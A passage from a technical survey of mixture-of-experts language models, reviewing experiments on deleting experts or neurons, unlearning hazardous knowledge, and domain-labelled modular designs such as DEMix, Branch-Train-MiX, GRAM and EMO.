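| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 71.5 | 5.1 | 72.6 |

The random runs show that the damage doesn't come from the number of experts removed. But Su and colleagues found the same super experts whether they used web text, Chinese exams, mathematics or code, and removing those experts lowered the score on every benchmark. Someone who tested only mathematics would see an enormous drop and might wrongly conclude that these experts specialize in mathematics.

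When experts were removed from DeepSeek-R1, its average score over five tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%, while perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. An experiment that removes experts and measures only perplexity could miss a loss of ability this large.

*The Illusion of Specialization* uses the term "standing committee" for the few experts in a layer that rank high in nearly every domain. The paper tests these experts by masking one layer's committee at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The router then spreads its weight over the remaining experts. The table shows how this affected the model's answers to MMLU questions.

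| Masked layer | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% | 19% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% | 14% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% | 5% |

Super experts can't explain the losses in layers 10 and 26, because this model's two super experts are in layers 3 and 4. Lost knowledge isn't a full explanation either. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing but could still name a letter would get about 25% of them right. With the committee of layer 26 masked, the model got 5% right, so it had probably lost some of its ability to read the question or give an answer in the expected form.

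The paper acknowledges that it doesn't systematically compare masking the committee with masking random experts or equally active experts outside it. The committee can receive up to 70% of the routing weight in a layer, so masking any experts with that much weight might do similar damage. The results also combine all subjects, so they don't show whether masking reduces performance in law as much as in medicine.

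For each token, Dai and colleagues blocked the highest-scoring fraction of experts, and the router picked its usual number from the rest. Prediction error rose faster in DeepSeekMoE than in a GShard model that had predicted text equally well before the blocking. They concluded that DeepSeekMoE's experts are less redundant. This test measures how well the router's next choices can replace its first ones. It can't connect an expert to a subject, because the blocked experts change from token to token.

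The DeepSeekMoE researchers also switched off the model's shared expert, which processes every token, and activated one more routed expert to keep computation the same. The routed experts could not replace it, and the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, equivalent to a fall of about 45% in the probability of the correct next token.

### Removing a domain's neurons

Zhou and colleagues found that a domain's most important neurons are spread over many experts, so they also tested deleting individual neurons. For each of their nine groups of text, they set the top 10% of neurons in every layer to zero and ran tests from the same domain. As controls, they removed either a random 10% of neurons or the 10% with the lowest importance across domains. The table shows the scores for Qwen3.5, in percent.

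| Test | Full model | Random 10% removed | Top 10% for the domain's free text removed | Top 10% for the domain's multiple-choice text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval) | 98.2 | 93.3 | 0.0 | not tested |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 97.1 | 96.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | 65.4 | 60.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| Chinese exams (CMMLU) | 85.2 | 83.6 | 76.9 | 43.8 |

The other models show a similar pattern for code and mathematics, and the losses clearly depend on which neurons are removed. Across all six models, removing the code neurons reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less, while removing random neurons never lowered any test score by more than 15.9 points.

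However, Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on the matching domain. A model without its code neurons might also fail at mathematics, or no longer write coherent text. This is a serious possibility because they removed every neuron in a domain's top set, including those that other domains share. In their earlier analysis, which used the top 6.25%, only 28% to 40% of a domain's neurons were exclusive to it. Removing only the exclusive neurons and running all nine tests would show whether the damage is limited to the matching domain.

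Qwen3.5 still scored 76.9% on Chinese exams after losing its top neurons for Chinese free text, so this removal didn't break the model. Removing the neurons for Chinese multiple-choice text did far more damage, which suggests that much of the loss is in handling the multiple-choice format. In three of the other models, including OLMoE, either removal lowered exam scores to 24–30%, close to guessing.

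The evidence is weakest for medicine. The possible answers in PubMedQA are "yes", "no" and "maybe", and always answering "yes" would score 55.2%. Qwen1.5-MoE's score rose from 14.6% to 46.4% after it lost its neurons for medical multiple-choice text. Before the removal it answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and afterwards it mostly answered "yes" or "no". Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise to this change in answers and exclude the result. Falls in the medical score need the same caution, because they could also come from a change in the model's most common answer.

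### Losing a language but not the mathematics

The clearest selective losses in an ordinary MoE model concern languages. Chen and colleagues, who blocked each language's exclusive experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, also checked whether the model wrote its mathematics answers in the language of the question. Blocking the experts in the late layers had these effects, in percent:

| Language | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Right language before | Right language after |
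|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| English | 92.8 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

The model solved French problems as well as before, but its answers hardly ever stayed in French and instead mixed languages. The same thing happened in a translation test, even when the task was only to reproduce a text in the same language.

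Blocking Swahili's experts in the early layers had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell sharply because the model kept misreading the problems, but the share of answers in Swahili rose from 90.8% to 95.6%. General damage to the model probably wouldn't produce both effects.

Blocking other languages' experts in the late layers changed a language's consistency by at most 0.2 points on average. This is a fairly strict control for French, which has very few exclusive experts, because English and Chinese have many more and blocking those left French almost unchanged. However, blocking French's own experts removed the habit of answering in French, not a body of knowledge. An engineer who wants to remove medicine from a model needs to remove medical knowledge, and the late layers may have little to do with that.

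### Monet: deletion with very many tiny experts

There is little evidence that researchers can remove a single subject from an ordinary MoE language model. Dong and colleagues removed the experts exclusive to one subject but measured the effect on only three subjects, and Zhou and colleagues tested only the subject matching the removed experts. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) made the fullest comparison in *MONET*. They built a model with 262,144 experts per layer, deleted the experts for each of 14 subjects in turn, and measured performance on all 14 each time.

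Researchers hoped that very small experts would each have a single role. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found support for this in image models by switching off one expert at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell for each class of image. With 32 experts, switching off a single one could lower accuracy for alligators, limousines and quilts. As the number of experts rose to 1,024, more of them affected only one class.

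Storing 262,144 separate networks per layer would take far too much memory, so Monet assembles its experts from parts. In one version, each layer stores 512 first halves, with weights $U_i$, and 512 second halves, with weights $V_j$. Any first half can combine with any second half, which gives 512 × 512 experts:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b^1_i) + b^2_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and the $b$ terms are learned constants. Deleting expert (32, 49) blocks that one combination of halves but leaves their weights in place, because 512 experts share each half and the other combinations still use them. Even a perfectly selective deletion in Monet would therefore cut off a route to some knowledge without necessarily destroying the weights that store it.

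Training used no domain labels, but it included an extra loss that favored confident routing. Some of the resulting experts respond to meaning as well as to the token. For example, two experts respond to "Bay", one in phrases like "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian".

Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability was at least twice as high in that subject as in any other. On average, each subject got 2.2% of the experts. No expert in OLMoE met the twofold threshold, so for comparison they removed the experts that most often ranked as the most active in each subject. The table shows the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, for selected subjects.

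| Experts deleted | Monet: same subject | Monet: average of the 13 others | OLMoE: same subject | OLMoE: average of the 13 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −4.7 | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| Chemistry | −5.5 | −0.3 | −4.5 | −3.1 |
| Computer science | −1.1 | −0.5 | −9.5 | −0.4 |
| Health | −3.2 | 0.0 | −4.6 | −1.7 |
| Law | −0.8 | −0.2 | −8.0 | −5.0 |
| Mathematics | −3.1 | 0.0 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
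| Average over all 14 | −2.7 | −0.2 | −4.9 | −2.2 |

Monet's losses are much more selective than OLMoE's, and those that spread mostly reach neighbouring subjects. Deleting the biology experts lowered the health score by 1.9 points, and deleting the physics experts lowered the chemistry score by 1.7 points, more than the 1.2 that physics itself lost. Biology's score fell 4.7 points when its own experts were deleted, but on average it hardly changed when another subject's were. Deletions aimed at other subjects are only a rough control, because subjects differ in how many experts they have and how heavily the model uses them.

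The losses look small partly because the model's scores were low to begin with. Monet models of about this size score 34% to 35% on MMLU, only nine or ten points above guessing, so an average loss of 2.7 points is more than a quarter of that margin. This is still far from removing the model's ability in a subject, and its law score changed almost not at all.

Surprisingly, deleting OLMoE's computer science experts lowered its computer science score by 9.5 points and its scores in other subjects by 0.4 on average. This loss was more selective than any in Monet's half of the table, even though OLMoE is an ordinary model and none of its experts had passed the test for specialization. But computer science is only one of 14 subjects, and the law result, with heavy losses in every subject, is more typical. Repeating the experiment with experts used equally often as a control would show whether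 some subjects are separable even in ordinary models.

The losses were larger for programming languages. In a Monet model trained on code, Park and colleagues measured the share of problems solved in at least one of 100 attempts. Deleting the Python experts lowered the Python score by 30.6 points and the scores for five other languages by an average of 1.1. JavaScript lost the least from deleting its own experts. Its score fell by 9.1 points, and the other languages' scores fell by an average of 1.4. Programming languages differ in their keywords and punctuation, so experts that respond to tokens could produce some of this separation.

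They also looked for experts that tended to run when the model produced toxic text. On prompts likely to provoke such text, deleting 4.1% of the experts on this basis cut the probability of a toxic continuation from 93% to 77% and left the average score on eight general tests unchanged. Deleting 14.4% cut the probability to 56% and lowered the average score from 47.8% to 46.7%.

### Unlearning and the router's shortcut

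Instead of deleting experts, engineers can fine-tune a model to forget. This is called unlearning. They prepare a forget set, with text about the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, with text on which the model should stay good. Training then minimizes

$$\ell_f + \lambda\,\ell_r$$

where $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, $\ell_r$ is low when it does well on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

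Training can lower $\ell_f$ in an MoE model by changing the expert that holds the knowledge, or by changing the router so that the expert no longer runs. Suppose expert 7 holds details of a software exploit, and the router gives it a score of 2.0 and expert 12 a score of 1.9. If only one expert runs, a slight change to the router's weights can send tokens about the exploit to expert 12 and leave expert 7 intact. Training then modifies expert 12, which never held the exploit, and damages whatever it normally does.

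*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that as unlearning went on in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the router chose fewer and fewer of the experts it had originally used for the forget set. Freezing the router's weights didn't stop the shift, because changes to experts in one layer alter the hidden states that reach the next layer's router. Standard unlearning methods also harmed general ability much more in two MoE models than in two dense ones.

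Their remedy, SEUF, changes a single expert. They run text from the forget set through the model, average the router weight of every expert, and pick the highest. Then they fine-tune only this expert and its router, about 0.06% of the parameters in the two main models. An extra loss keeps the expert active during training:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \lVert g - a \rVert^2$$

Here $g$ is the list of router outputs for the layer, and $a$ is 1 for the target expert and 0 for the rest. If three experts have outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is the target, the loss is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. The loss falls to zero when the target gets all the weight.

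The table shows results with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal response to the forget set. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so a lower score means more forgetting. Guessing gives a score of 25%.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
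| RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| RMU on one random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

In Qwen1.5-MoE, changing a random expert removed much less of the hazardous knowledge than changing the chosen one. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, changing a random expert caused slightly more forgetting than changing the chosen one, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.4 points. On the other benchmark, which tests knowledge of real-world facts, changing the chosen expert caused more forgetting in both models.

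The forgotten knowledge was probably not stored in a single expert. In another experiment, Zhuang and colleagues took the top expert from each of several layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and fine-tuned one at a time until forgetting reached about the same level. Five of these experts led to nearly the same MMLU score, between 54.4% and 54.9%. Five experts can hardly each have been the only place where the same knowledge was stored. More likely, fine-tuning made the expert disturb the hidden state whenever the topic came up, which stopped the later layers from using knowledge stored elsewhere.

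Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, restrict the router instead and leave all the experts free to change. For text in the retain set, the router must keep choosing the experts it chose before. If expert $j$ was among those chosen for a hidden state $x$, any update $u$ to its row of router weights must satisfy

$$u \cdot x = 0$$

so that its score for $x$ stays the same. Suppose $x$ is (1, 0) and training proposes the update (0.3, 0.5). GRIP removes the part that points along $x$ and applies (0, 0.5), which still lets the router treat other text differently. An expert that wasn't chosen has more freedom. If its score was 1.2 and the lowest score among the chosen experts was 2.0, its score may rise by anything less than 0.8.

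Enforcing this for the whole retain set at every step would take too much computation, so GRIP enforces it for one small batch at a time, which makes training take 1.71 times as long. A version that needs less computation lets the router change during training and corrects it once at the end.

Zhu and colleagues tested both versions on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using RMU and the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Forgetting was about equal for every method, with accuracy of 24% to 28% on the forget questions. Accuracy on the material to be retained was 35% with plain RMU, 58% with SEUF, and 65% to 66% with GRIP. Freezing the router's weights gave only 32%, which confirms that it doesn't keep the routes in place.

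To test whether the forgotten knowledge was still in the model, they sent the tokens of questions about it back to the experts that the original router had chosen. This raised accuracy from 26% to 37% for ordinary unlearning, from 25% to 33% for SEUF, and from 24% to 27% for GRIP. In the first two cases, some of the knowledge had survived in experts that the router no longer used. SEUF's weaker result compared with GRIP is consistent with hazardous knowledge being spread over several experts, but SEUF also restrains the router less strictly, which could explain part of the difference.

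Putting five example questions and answers in the prompt also recovered lost accuracy, raising it after ordinary unlearning to 38%, about as much as forcing the original experts to run. After GRIP, the same prompt raised accuracy to 28%, close to the 27% of a dense model that had gone through unlearning.

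## Assigning experts to domains by label

Ordinary MoE training doesn't reward a model for keeping its medical knowledge in one place, and load balancing can spread that knowledge out. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) argues that language models should be modular by design, with a separate component for each domain that engineers can add or remove. If only one expert per layer learns from a collection of medical papers, no other expert can hold a copy of what it learned from them, so the delete test is much more likely to succeed.

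### One expert per source

The DEMix models learned from eight collections of mostly English text: news sentences, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. Every feed-forward layer has eight experts, one per collection, and there is no learned router. If a document has the label $d$, then expert $j$ gets the weight

$$g_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

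for every token of the document and in every layer. The medical experts of all the layers therefore form a column through the whole network.

Gururangan and colleagues train the model by dividing the processors among the domains. Each group of processors holds one domain's experts and receives batches of text from that domain only. After a batch, the group updates its own experts, while all the groups together update the attention layers and the embedding table. A court opinion therefore changes the legal experts and the shared parameters, but not the experts for the other seven domains. Every domain gets the same amount of training, so the model needs no load balancing.

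Once the model is in use, a text may have no label, or may fit several. The model then estimates how probable each domain is from the words it has read so far, using Bayes' rule:

$$p(D = j \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_{<t} \mid D = j)\; p(D = j)}{\sum_{j'} p(x_{<t} \mid D = j')\; p(D = j')}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $p(x_{<t} \mid D = j)$ is the probability the model assigns to this text when it uses the experts for domain $j$. The prior $p(D = j)$ can be estimated from a sample of similar text, about 100,000 tokens in the best-performing version. The final prediction is the average of the domains' predictions, weighted by each domain's posterior probability.

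Suppose the mixture uses only the medical and news experts, with equal priors, and the medical experts assign the text so far four times the probability that the news experts do. The weights are then 0.8 for the medical experts and 0.2 for the news experts. If the medical experts give the next word "virus" a probability of 0.30 and the news experts give it 0.05, the mixed prediction is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.25.

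### Removing a domain's expert

Gururangan and colleagues ran the delete test on their smallest model, which has about 512 million parameters. They switched off one domain's experts, spread the mixing weight over the other seven domains' experts, and measured perplexity on the removed domain. For comparison, they also trained models from scratch with a collection of old books in place of that domain.

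| Domain | All experts | Domain's experts removed | Trained without the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Reddit | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
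| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Removing a domain's expert raised perplexity, on average, 83% of the way to the level of a model trained without the domain. The figure was 87% for court opinions but only 65% for medical papers. The model's remaining knowledge of the domain was probably in the attention layers and the embedding table, which had learned from all eight collections. Gururangan and colleagues warn that, because of these shared parts, removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the domain.

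For web pages and news articles, removing the domain's expert hurt performance more than never training on the domain. Gururangan and colleagues take this as a sign that most domain-specific learning happens in the experts. I expect the books used in place of the missing domain also mattered a little, because they gave the comparison models an extra expert for general prose.

They don't report how a removal affects the other domains, but the design makes much damage unlikely. A court opinion still uses the experts for its own domain, and only the small weight on the removed experts has to shift to others. In an ordinary MoE model, preserving the other domains is the hard half of the delete test.

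However, the labels mark a text's source rather than its topic, so web pages about diabetes trained the web experts, and Reddit threads about side effects trained the Reddit experts. Deleting the medical experts removes what the model learned from research papers but leaves the medical knowledge it learned from other sources. The experiment also measures only how well the model predicts papers. It doesn't test the model on medical questions or test whether a little further training would restore the lost ability.

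### Adding a learned router

*Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) separated the domains even more strictly at first, then let a router choose among the resulting experts. It started with three copies of Llama-2 7B, a dense model from Meta, and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. This made the copies' abilities uneven. For example, the mathematics copy solved 39.5% of a set of school problems, up from 14.7%, but its score on trivia questions fell from 58.5% to 37.1%. FlexOlmo is another model with experts trained by domain.

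They then merged the three copies and the original model into one MoE model. In each layer, the four feed-forward networks became four experts. They averaged the copies' weights for everything else, including attention, assuming these parts are less specialized. They added a new router that picks two experts per token, and trained the whole model on 80 billion tokens of mixed text.

The domain split remained only in part after this. Code problems went mostly to the code expert and factual questions mostly to the Wikipedia expert. But mathematics problems, especially school problems, often went to the code expert and the original model's expert. Competition problems went more often to the mathematics expert than school problems did.

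Without load balancing, the router sent most tokens to the mathematics expert whatever the task, and the code expert, which had trained on 210 billion tokens, was rarely used. In a shorter training run, leaving out load balancing lowered the score on HumanEval, the Python test, from 27.4% to 19.5% and raised the score on school mathematics from 29.8% to 34.6%. Balancing by micro-batch can keep experts from developing domain preferences, but here load balancing kept an already specialized expert in use.

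Freezing the experts during this run barely changed the scores. The experts evidently contained their domain knowledge before the merger, and the joint training mainly adjusted the router and the averaged parts. An expert can therefore contain a domain's knowledge even if the router sends text from that domain to other experts.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that the experts' specialization "partially remains". They didn't delete any experts, so we don't know how much coding ability the model would have lost without the code expert. Judging by the routing, removing it would probably have hurt performance on school mathematics too.

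### Objections to labels

Assigning experts by label can fail when some labels are missing. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, with one DEMix expert per layer for stories that mention forests or trees and another for all other stories. Deleting the forest expert made the model worse at forest stories when all of them were labelled, but better at them when some labels were missing. The unlabelled forest stories had gone to the other expert, which was also trained on far more text overall and so predicted forest stories better than the forest expert did.

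Using a document's source as its label avoids most of the labeling work, since the source comes with the data, but sources overlap. The largest DEMix model classified Reddit text as about 80% Reddit, 11% web page and 8% news. When Gururangan and colleagues used only the expert that matched the label, perplexity on Reddit was 30.6, compared with 28.4 for a dense model. They concede that a fixed division into domains is too rigid, and they address this by mixing the experts. Mixing lowered perplexity on Reddit to 28.1, though perplexity on web pages and news articles remained slightly higher than the dense model's.

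A fixed set of labels also can't cover every domain users will bring. DEMix handles this well because engineers can add a domain by copying the experts closest to it and training only the copies, which preserves what the model had already learned. After Gururangan and colleagues added experts for eight new domains to the largest model, its perplexity on those domains fell from 17.0 to 12.5, and its perplexity on the original eight stayed at 13.4. Training dense models further on a new domain raised their perplexity on the old ones by 17% to 70%, depending on model size.

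DEMix's advantage over a dense model on its training domains was much smaller in the largest models than in the smallest. In the smallest, DEMix with mixing had a perplexity of 17.8, compared with 20.6 for the dense model. In the largest, the figures were 13.4 and 13.8. At that size, a dense model trained on equal amounts of each domain, with a domain label at the start of each text, matched DEMix's 13.4 without separate experts for each domain.

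Gururangan and colleagues also compared DEMix with GShard, whose learned router chooses experts token by token. At the largest size, GShard had better perplexity on the training domains (12.7 against 13.4, where lower is better) and slightly worse perplexity on new ones (17.2 against 17.0). The comparison favors GShard, which had 52.5 billion parameters to DEMix's 7 billion. But GShard's router spread every domain over nearly all the experts, so there were no domain-specific experts to remove.

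Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared their merged model with one that keeps the four networks whole, picks the two whose training text most resembles the input, and averages their predictions. The merged model averaged 47.9% over a range of tests, compared with 43.4% for the unmerged one. Some of this gain must come from the merged model's extra 80 billion tokens of training. An MoE model they built from four identical copies of Llama-2, with no separate domain training and slightly more computation, averaged 47.3%. So training by domain added little to overall quality. Its main advantage was that the copies could train independently, which let the model process twice as much text for the same computation.

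### GRAM

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) reports the strongest recent removal result. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive domain to every feed-forward layer of a dense model. The original network, called the core, runs for every token. During training, labels determine which modules run with it. GRAM has no learned router, so it isn't an MoE in the usual sense. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both run. Every virology batch updates the module, but only about half of them update the core and the other shared parts. On general text, a random module sometimes runs too, so that the core works with or without modules. To remove virology, engineers switch off its module.

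The main test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialized code. The table gives compute ratios, where 0.5 means the model predicts a domain as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training. Data filtering means training a separate model without the unwanted text. LoRA here means training a model on general text, freezing it, and then training a small add-on for each domain. MaxEnt is an unlearning method applied after training. The last column gives results after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each removed domain. The figures come from the project page of Roland and colleagues.

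| Method | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA (one model) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt (five models) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM comes close to filtering, and fine-tuning restores only a little more of what GRAM removed than of what filtering removed. MaxEnt scores best before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning reverses nearly all of its effect. Results also vary widely around the average for removed domains. With only the virology module on, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. A model evidently learns from general text and code much of what it needs to predict a cybersecurity paper, and switching off a module can't remove that knowledge.

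The researchers repeated the test at seven sizes, keeping virology and removing the other three domains. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's ratio for the removed domains fell from 0.70 to 0.42, and filtering's from 0.67 to 0.42. After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio was 1.09 in the smallest model, so none of the removal had survived, and 0.45 in the largest. Part of this trend comes from the test itself, because the fine-tuning sample stayed the same size while the training data grew. The sample was equal to about a fifth of a domain's training text for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of its own size, and Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. All of these results concern prediction error, so they don't show how well the models would answer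 questions or carry out harmful tasks.

### Modules, labels or gradients?

GRAM combines separate modules, labels and control over which weights learn from which text. Roland and colleagues varied that control in a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the removable domains. They changed only the share of topic batches that could update the core.

| Core learns from topic text | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
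|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When the core learned from all the topic text, fine-tuning could restore most of what deleting the modules removed, even though the modules were separate and correctly labelled. Keeping the topic text away from the core made the removal much more thorough, but somewhat worsened performance on everything else. This is good evidence that thorough removal depends mostly on controlling which parts of the model receive gradient updates from the topic text.

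The LoRA results fit this explanation. LoRA has none of GRAM's special training rules, but its core is never trained on the sensitive text, and it removed domains at least as well. The kind of module seems to matter little, since swapping GRAM's small networks for LoRA add-ons, or the reverse, hardly changed the results in models with 100 million parameters. DEMix keeps each domain's text away from the other experts but lets it update attention and the embedding table, which may be why its models stayed fairly good at predicting medical papers.

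Modules still have to be the right size for their domains. Roland and colleagues trained a DEMix model on the same stories, with one expert for each of the four topics and one for the other 44. It reached a ratio of only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep. They attribute this to the lack of a shared core, which forced each expert to learn basic English from its own small share of the text. That could explain the result on the four topics, but the general expert had most of the stories to learn from and did almost as badly. The equal size of the experts, or some detail of the rerun, may be part of the cause.

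Labels matter less than the DEMix experiment with forest stories suggests. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on data with half of the labels removed, and let every part of GRAM learn from the unlabelled text. GRAM's ratio for removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which treated unlabelled text as general. After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, still below theirs. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found a similar advantage over filtering when removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with some wrong labels.

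The proposed explanation is that a module that has begun to specialize in virology also picks up most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts. Nobody has tested this directly in GRAM. Half the labels were missing at random, whereas real labelling errors would probably cluster in borderline texts that give a module the weakest signal, such as a general biology paper with one section on viruses.

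None of the GRAM experiments includes a learned router that picks experts for each token. The Branch-Train-MiX results show that such a router can assign tokens without regard to domain, even when training has already divided the experts by domain. Wang and colleagues use a learned router without domain labels, relying only on document boundaries to decide which experts should be used together.

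## Letting domain groups form from document boundaries

A document usually stays on one subject, so its boundaries provide some of the information that a domain label would, and the training data already includes them. Wang and colleagues used these boundaries to train EMO, a model in which all the tokens in a document must share a limited pool of experts. The router selects the pool, which can differ between documents.

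EMO falls between two older designs. A standard router chooses experts for each token separately. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes work by Fan and colleagues (2024) in which the router sends all the tokens in a sequence to the same expert. Those experts came to handle recognizable topics without any labels. EMO chooses experts for each token, but only from the document's pool.

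### One pool per document

In each layer, the router first gives every token $t$ a probability $p_t(i)$ for each routed expert $i$, as usual. EMO averages these probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens, and the $d$ experts with the highest averages form the pool $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and divides the rest by their sum $s_t$, so that they add up to 1:

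$$\hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{s_t} \quad \text{for each expert } i \text{ in the pool}$$

Each token goes to the $k$ experts with the highest $\hat p_t$. The layer sums their outputs, weighted by $\hat p_t$, and adds the output of a shared expert.

Suppose a layer has ten routed experts, with a pool of four and two active per token, and a medical document consists of the tokens "patient", "dose" and "the".

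| Token | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 5 | Expert 7 | Expert 8 | Other five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| dose | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| the | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

None of the other five experts averages more than 0.05, so the pool is experts 2, 5, 7 and 8. "Patient" and "dose" go to experts 2 and 5, as they would in a standard model. A standard router would send "the" to experts 3 and 7, but expert 3 is outside the pool, so "the" goes to experts 7 and 8, with weights of 0.16 / 0.51 = 0.31 and 0.15 / 0.51 = 0.29. In a tax law document with a different pool, "the" might go to expert 3.

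Experts outside the pool don't run, so they learn nothing from the document. Experts in the pool get better at processing both the document's common words and its technical ones, and the router becomes more likely to choose them together for similar documents. Groups of experts can therefore form around recurring kinds of text.

The average covers the whole document, including words that come after the token being routed, so a model that is still writing a text can't compute it. In the keep tests, the experts the engineers keep replace the pool.

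### Why the pool size varies and balancing spans many documents

The pool size $d$ can range from $k$, which forces every token of a document to use the same experts, to the full number of routed experts, which makes EMO a standard model. Wang and colleagues first fixed $d$ at 32, but the resulting model worked best with exactly 32 experts per layer, scoring 36.6% on MMLU with 32 and 33.6% with all of them. They then drew $d$ at random from the full range for each document. This raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them, and the score with 8 experts rose from 29.6% to 33.7%.

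The main model has 127 routed experts and activates 8 per token, so its pools average about 67 experts. Only about a fifth of documents get a pool of 32 or fewer, so training restricts the choice of experts fairly loosely for most documents.

Load balancing within a micro-batch can keep domain preferences from forming, and it would also work against the pools. Suppose a micro-batch held one document from the example above, and its tokens and router probabilities were spread evenly over the four experts in the pool. The balancing loss would be 10 × 4 × (¼ × ¼), or 2.5, and training would push the router to use all ten experts. If the loss is instead computed over many documents whose pools together use every expert equally, it is 1, the value for perfect balance. Wang and colleagues say in their announcement that the two aims then complement each other. In their training runs, balancing over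 the larger batch also removed many of the sudden jumps in gradient size that made training unstable.

### A matched comparison

Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture, which has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token. Both were trained on 1 trillion tokens of OLMoE's training data, followed by 50 billion more in a final phase with a falling learning rate. The standard model is a fair baseline because it performs about as well as OLMoE, which was trained on five times as many tokens. It seems to have used the wider form of load balancing, since a note in the paper lists micro-batch balancing among the outdated features of OLMoE that the new models lack.

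When no experts are removed, the two models perform similarly. EMO averages 63.1% on nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 63.9% for the standard model, and 57.9% on five tests that require written answers, compared with 59.7%. EMO scored lower on four of the five measures that Wang and colleagues report, and smaller training runs of 130 billion tokens showed the same pattern. The pools therefore probably reduce performance slightly, although Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches the standard model.

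For the keep tests, they divided MMLU into 16 domains and MMLU-Pro into 13, and chose a separate set of experts for each domain. They ranked the experts by router probability on 40% of each domain's questions and tested the smaller model on the other 60%. They treated GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a single domain. The table shows scores from Wang and colleagues, in percent, without fine-tuning.

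| Experts kept | MMLU: standard | MMLU: EMO | MMLU-Pro: standard | MMLU-Pro: EMO | GSM8K: standard | GSM8K: EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
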